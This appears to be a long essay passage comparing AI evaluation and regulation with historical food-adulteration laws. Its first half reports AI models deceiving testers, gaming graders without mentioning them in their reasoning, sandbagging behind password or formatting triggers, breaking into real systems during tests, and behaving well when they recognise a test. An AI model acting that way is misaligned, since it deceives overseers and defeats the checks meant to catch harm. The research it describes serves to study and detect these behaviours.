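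Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts in 2026, after Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

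The results of that search were easier to confirm than those of a search for deception, because breaking into a computer leaves traces, such as addresses and commands, that a reviewer can find in the right transcript. A reviewer who opens a transcript flagged by a deception probe may find only a plausible answer.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another AI model can read these steps for signs of bad intent. Sometimes the intent is explicit. In one of the o3 runs, the model wrote that OpenAI's leaders treated any lie as a failure, considered how the grader would mark the work, and decided to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, which it called "explicit deception".

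But a model can act on something without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30 to 32 per cent. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts therefore contained such actions with no mention of the grader in the reasoning. The same paper reports that Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the task nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

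A model's written reasoning steps are most informative when a task is too hard to do without them. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) reviewed the argument and replied that simple thoughts, such as noticing a test or favouring a bad goal, might still never appear in the written steps.

Training can also make this evidence unreliable. If a grader sees the reasoning and gives higher marks when it looks innocent, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before, much as melamine raised the nitrogen reading without adding protein. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders, but do not always succeed. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

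### Blind audits

Researchers can test how well all these methods work together by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the things it had learned graders wrongly favoured. Three of four teams discovered this. Those three could question the model and examine its internal numbers and training data, while the fourth could only question it, as a customer would.

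A harder audit, led by Britain's AI Security Institute and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went much worse. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to work out which ones did. One of the two, called Cedar, imitated the answers of a much weaker model on many kinds of task unless its input began with a password. The other, called Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. It did badly when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces and well when it was indented by two.

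The other three models did not have the behaviour being tested for, but the first team had given two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms. Baobab used too many double negatives, for example, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so its size suggested more capability than it had.

The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was hiding something.

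| Model | Hiding abilities? | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | No | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | No | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be released. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one of the guilty models, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

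Retraining was the most useful method. After training on a single worked example of the kind of task in the test, both deliberately underperforming models performed at their full ability. Some of the other models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

A regulator may not need to prove that a model underperformed deliberately. A rule about dangerous abilities depends on what a model can do, so an official could require a short round of training on the kind of task being tested before anyone measures the model's performance. Britain's food Act of 1875 avoided a similar problem when it stopped requiring proof that a grocer knew the milk was watered. But the training works only if the developer or the tester can retrain the model and has a correct answer to show it, which is awkward when the test is about making a new weapon. Taylor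 and colleagues also warn that training may reveal hidden abilities more easily in models with a planted password than in models that came to underperform in some other way.

### Whether staged deception is the real thing

That warning applies to nearly every number above. A chemist can check a test for watered milk by adding water to milk, because the result really is watered milk. It is much harder to produce an example of deception and be sure it is genuine.

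Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use examples from animals and poker to explain why AI deception has no dependable test. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. The most dangerous AI deception would resemble the bluff. But a model trained to give wrong answers whenever it meets a certain phrase may be closer to the opossum, and a detector that recognises one kind of deception may not recognise the other.

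Researchers also often get models to lie by giving them a fictional role, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar is trying to deceive anyone. In other experiments, the instructions may change what the model treats as true. A statement that contradicts what it said elsewhere would then look like a lie without being one. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including using the model's written reasoning to decide which examples are deceptive. They think this method is sound for current models but may not remain so.

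Their standard is stricter than the one courts apply to people, since a jury can infer intent from what the defendant did, said and stood to gain. Legislators could also forbid misleading reports whatever their cause, just as Zhang and colleagues score reports without considering intent. An inspector could enforce such a rule wherever there is a log to compare with the report. The rule would not catch a model that behaves well only while someone is checking, because the inspector would find nothing wrong in the logs.

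### Models that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, makes such a model possible in practice. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the humans in the study.

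There are signs that recognising a test can change what a model does. When Højmark and colleagues set a user's wishes against a grader's, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. Another model also appeared to put the user first, but it reasoned that it should do so because graders would reward it.

By 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, had become a central point of dispute about company safety reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work it was given. METR's main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that the model was well behaved.

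Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 out of 1,000 real sessions, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it could not recognise tests, an evaluator who ran 5,000 of them would expect to see the harmful behaviour five times, and would almost certainly see it at least once. Because it recognises most tests, the expected number falls to one half, and there is a 61 per cent chance that the evaluator never sees the behaviour.

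The comparison with food is weakest here because a model can respond to the test itself. Milk did not change when an inspector bought it, and its fat content stayed the same in the sealed bottle whoever tested it. Volkswagen's cars also responded to tests, but they did so through software written for the purpose, and a model may contain no such software for investigators to find.

### Getting round the model's awareness

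Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by copying real working sessions and by keeping the tests out of training data. Surprise inspections work on shopkeepers partly because any customer might be the inspector. Similarly, a model that could never rule out a test would have to behave well all the time to pass. Rare, high-stakes situations are the hardest to disguise, and they are also the ones that worry people most.

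Developers can also watch what a model does after release, outside tests. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR said it was more confident because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. This evidence is useful for faults that show up often, but it comes too late to prevent the first serious one and is of little use for detecting deception that no user notices.

Internal measurements offer another kind of independence. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its grader instead of describing the grader during the test, partly because a capable model might treat such a description as a trick. They suggest the same approach for other behaviours that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. They also describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found and suppressed the activations that represented the grader. The model's behaviour changed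 and its training score fell, so those activations had been affecting what it did.

These measurements need access to the model. A public analyst could buy a pint of milk without the dairy's help, but an outsider cannot retrain or probe a closed model unless the company allows it. The measurements also take a lot of work. To measure preferences about coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each version of o3 they studied.

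### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic has to judge the risk from misalignment, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, without a dependable test for such aims. In its August 2026 risk report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating in the previous report was "very low", according to a blog post on the new one, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

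Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known faults would do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards should catch much of what remains. The report lists among its limitations that hidden abilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

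In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

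Limited ability is a sensible reason for reassurance, because a model cannot carry out a plan that is beyond it, whatever its aims. Ability is also easier to measure than aims. But this reassurance will stop being justified as models improve, and it depends on the models not having underperformed when their ability was tested.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had more access when it later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative before *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published.

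More access alone would not supply a test. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests of good behaviour. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods behind the "low" rating would have detected a higher risk, which makes the rating similar to a food chemist's report of "none found" when the detection limit is unknown.

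## AI rules written before their tests

The European Union, California and Anthropic all wrote AI rules that rely on measurements nobody had settled yet, as the British Parliament did with milk. New York City's law on hiring software relies on an established measure but has had other problems. So far, these rules have fared about as unevenly as the early food laws.

### Europe's postponed duties

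The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. National Law Review lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The Act also covers AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data, write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs automatically. A person must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Before selling the system, the maker must show that it meets these requirements, and for most of the listed uses the maker can do the assessment itself.

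An inspector can check documents and logs much as the FDA checks a soy sauce maker's ingredient records. Checking accuracy requires a test, but the Act specifies neither a method nor a minimum score. Suppose a program picks job applicants for interview. One tester finds that experienced recruiters agree with 85 per cent of its choices. Another finds that only 60 per cent of the people it picked were doing well in the job a year later. Both results can be correct, and the Act does not specify which one counts or whether 60 per cent is enough.

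The European Commission expected technical standards to supply this detail. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, to write them by April 2025. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if a company does, officials must presume it meets the duties the standards cover. The standards bodies missed the deadline. Their first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, dealt with quality management, which inspectors can largely check from records.

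The committee was delayed partly because it started before legislators had agreed on the final Act, so its instructions kept changing. Existing international standards also dealt mostly with risks to the organisation using an AI system, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. National delegations had to agree on each text, which had to suit products as different as credit scoring and exam marking.

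Private interests may also have shaped the drafts. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that more than half the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

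By then the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun to apply. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy among the duties affected.

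People who think the rule should come first can still claim some success. CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, and the Commission's request gave it a list of standards to write and a deadline. Without a law, companies would have had much less reason to pay staff to debate what human oversight of a credit score involves. Britain's public analysts took about a year to agree on figures for a single food, so taking a few years to write standards for most of the economy does not seem especially slow.

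Those who want the test written before the rule can cite the postponement as evidence. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in 27 countries could have given different answers. The Commission evidently found this persuasive, since its original proposal, in November 2025, would have started the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the present dates as a final deadline. Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and kept the dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

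The law seems to have prompted the standards, but on a timetable that nobody could keep. Late standards don't explain why every duty had to wait. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late, and an inspector doesn't need an agreed measure of accuracy to check whether a system keeps logs. Legislators could have postponed only the accuracy requirement. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, which suggests that missing standards weren't the only reason for the delay.

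The closest parallel in food law is the British Act of 1872, which gave inspectors powers before analysts had agreed on limits for milk. Britain enforced the law anyway and convicted some honest milk sellers. The EU's delay protects honest companies from similar mistakes, but job applicants rejected by faulty programs have to wait longer for protection.

The extra time will help only if someone uses it well. A timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) shows that the Commission still has to publish guidelines on the general requirements, risk management and quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus mostly postponed them. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same complaints in December 2027.

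The Act also requires makers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, but this duty has the same weakness. Gasser and colleagues write in Issues in Science and Technology that a March 2026 report by NIST, the American standards institute, found that validated methods and even common terms for this monitoring were still at an early stage.

### Computing power as a proxy for danger

For the most capable general-purpose models, legislators chose something that a company can count. Training a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

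operations ≈ 6 × the model's internal numbers × the pieces of text used in training

Training a model with 400 billion internal numbers on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶, so only the EU's rules would cover this model. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days and California's in about 289.

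The laws also differ in the other criteria that can bring a model under their rules. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure as California.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations** | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶, including later retraining |
| **Can the law cover a model below the figure?** | Yes, if the Commission finds it comparably capable or influential | No |
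| **Can a company contest the figure's effect?** | Yes, by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk | No |
| **Other conditions** | None for most duties | The heaviest duties require annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Who can change the figure?** | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The EU's figure is a presumptive limit like those Britain set for milk in 1901. Officials presume that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the company can try to prove otherwise. The Commission can still designate a model below the figure after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. An early draft of the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 had a similar provision, which covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators removed that provision under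 political pressure.

Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues gave a different reason for a threshold when they proposed a registration scheme in 2023. They would set it just above the largest model then available, because governments did not know what companies were building beyond that point. The three expected the threshold to move. A threshold of this kind can work even if nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

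California's figure already misses some very capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the figure.

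If they do, Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" under California's law and must keep the general safety framework that the law requires. But the law requires reports on individual models only for those above the figure, so the company could release a smaller model at the frontier without a report.

Better training methods are the main reason for the mismatch. Suppose they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and would fall below the EU's threshold soon after the second year. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities.

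Belgium's butter limits failed in a similar way. The Reichert-Meissl number separated butter from margarine until manufacturers began to use coconut oil, partly for ordinary commercial reasons. AI companies likewise have good reasons to train more efficiently, whether or not a law counts operations. Belgium responded by tightening its limit, and Anthropic now proposes tightening the AI threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ training operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

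Belgium's stricter limit would have condemned a good deal of genuine butter. A lower compute threshold would do less harm because it triggers reports rather than a ban. Casper and colleagues' case for process rules allows for a crude proxy for triggering reports.

The proposal also fits poorly with the interests view, which predicts that large companies will favour rules that burden their rivals more. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. IT之家 reports that he also admitted Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures, so his expectation is hard to check.

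Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures either. Public estimates had generally been too high, and no one can tell from a model's replies how many operations went into training it. A milk analyst could check a dairy's figures by measuring the fat, but checking an AI company's figure requires its training records, or at least information about its chips and how long they ran.

A measure of the trained model itself might track ability more closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08. If that probability rises to 1 in 6, the loss falls to 1.79, so a lower loss means better prediction. Companies would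 promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which trains models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss, just as a dealer could skim milk and add water without changing the milk's density.

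### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring software had a usable test from the start. The council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios for sex and for race and ethnicity every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

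The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4, half the figure in the federal guidelines, and still comply with the law, though the result might help someone bring a discrimination case. An employer without enough data can use an audit based on other employers' applicants. The published figure may then show little about how the software treats that employer's own applicants.

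For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without these documents were breaking the law. The law covers software only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For instance, a score counts if it outweighs every other factor in the decision. An employer can decide that its managers give the score less weight than that and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that has no such software or one that is breaking the law.

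In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

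This closely resembles enforcement under Britain's Act of 1860, when a case began only if a customer suspected the food and paid for a test. Job applicants have even less information than milk drinkers did. They usually don't know what software an employer uses, how it scored them or how it scored anyone else. An applicant who received no notice can't tell whether one was due.

The comptroller's result also resembles Dublin's in the 1860s, where officials caught more milk sellers than officials elsewhere because they went out and took samples. In New York, the auditors used the same public websites as the city and found many more possible violations. Better bias tests would not have changed that difference. An official who could demand hiring records from a random selection of employers would learn much more, including whether employers that claimed an exemption qualified for it.

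The test-first view fits this case poorly, because the arithmetic is simple and the law still had little effect. The rule-first view doesn't fit much better, because a simple rule with few inspectors produced few audits, and there is little sign that those audits led to better ones.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

AI companies have also set limits for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a company specifies in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. To test this, a company could ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

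Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The concern is that models could improve so quickly that people lose the ability to check them. The speedup is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without its own AI.

In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that the risk was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

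Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A reader of the public version would probably have assumed a figure further below 2.

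METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

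METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the extra 0.9 can be split in that proportion, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. So even with a perfect measurement, whether the threshold has been met could depend on whether it counts every cause of faster progress or only AI.

A British food prosecutor could not win a case with an estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2, because the accused gets the benefit of the measurement's uncertainty. An AI safety threshold has a different purpose. A company that waited until the whole uncertainty interval was above 2 would probably act too late, so the doubt can reasonably count against it.

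Anthropic did something like this on 10 November 2026, when it stated in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its threshold. The policy applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A securities filing is a fairly good place for such a statement, because American law punishes companies that mislead investors.

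Others thought the threshold had already been crossed, or might have been. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR read this assessment together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that current progress already met the definition of "dramatic acceleration".

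The threshold has at least led to better measurement. In nine months the evidence went from a flawed staff survey to an outside review of training data, which gives some support to the rule-first view. But the tests may not keep up. The index relies on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have nearly mastered, so further improvement barely raises their scores. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure in public models.

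The closest case in food is the fat limit that large dairies set for their suppliers before the government adopted a similar figure. But the Aylesbury Dairy Company tested milk it was about to buy, and lost money if it accepted bad milk. Anthropic judges its own models, and strict judgments may delay its products.

### Evidence inside the company

Public analysts could repeat each other's work because anyone could buy milk, but outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

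METR stated its main conclusions and listed in general terms what it could not describe. The list includes estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge how strong it is. In 1896 the High Court held that magistrates had to know which standard for genuine milk an analyst had used. A court applying the same rule to AI could not accept METR's conclusions without seeing more of the evidence.

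The reviewers' position also depends on the company's goodwill. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Britain's 1875 Act dealt with conflicts of interest more firmly by barring anyone in the local food or drug trade from serving as analyst.

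Access to a company's internal models changes the results as well as people's confidence in them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. Including models the company had used internally ruled out that explanation and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Food inspectors didn't have this problem, because milk that never left the farm could not harm a customer. But an AI model can matter a great deal before anyone outside the company can use it, since the company may use it to build the next one.

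Hadfield notes that inventors of many earlier technologies relied on patents, which require them to publish how their inventions work. AI companies rely more on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its internal risk teams. This would reduce dependence on a single reviewer, but the company would still choose the evaluators.

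Official bodies differ in their power to make companies submit models for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models mainly by agreement with the companies. These tests can still find serious problems. In one British test that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But a body that tests by agreement can lose access to a company's models if the company withdraws.

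The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, which took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expanded the office's role. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The equivalent in 1875 was the £10 fine for a shopkeeper who refused to sell to an inspector.

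Legal access does not settle which tests to run. For models that pose systemic risk, the Act requires companies to follow protocols and use tools "reflecting the state of the art". Food regulators found Kjeldahl's method hard to replace because so many rules named it. The Act's wording avoids this problem, since a company can't defend an outdated evaluation on the grounds that the law once approved it. But experts may disagree about which method is best, and even the best one may be poor at detecting hidden aims. A company could run the most advanced deception probe available, find nothing, and meet its legal duty while learning little about whether its model has hidden aims.

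California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a different phrase from the EU's. They must follow their own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Courts can therefore enforce the thresholds a company sets, but this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to word them vaguely. A company that promises to stop at a twofold speed-up is easier to prosecute than one that promises to act when progress becomes "dramatic".

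The California law also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law gives officials no general right to test the model or inspect the records behind the summary.
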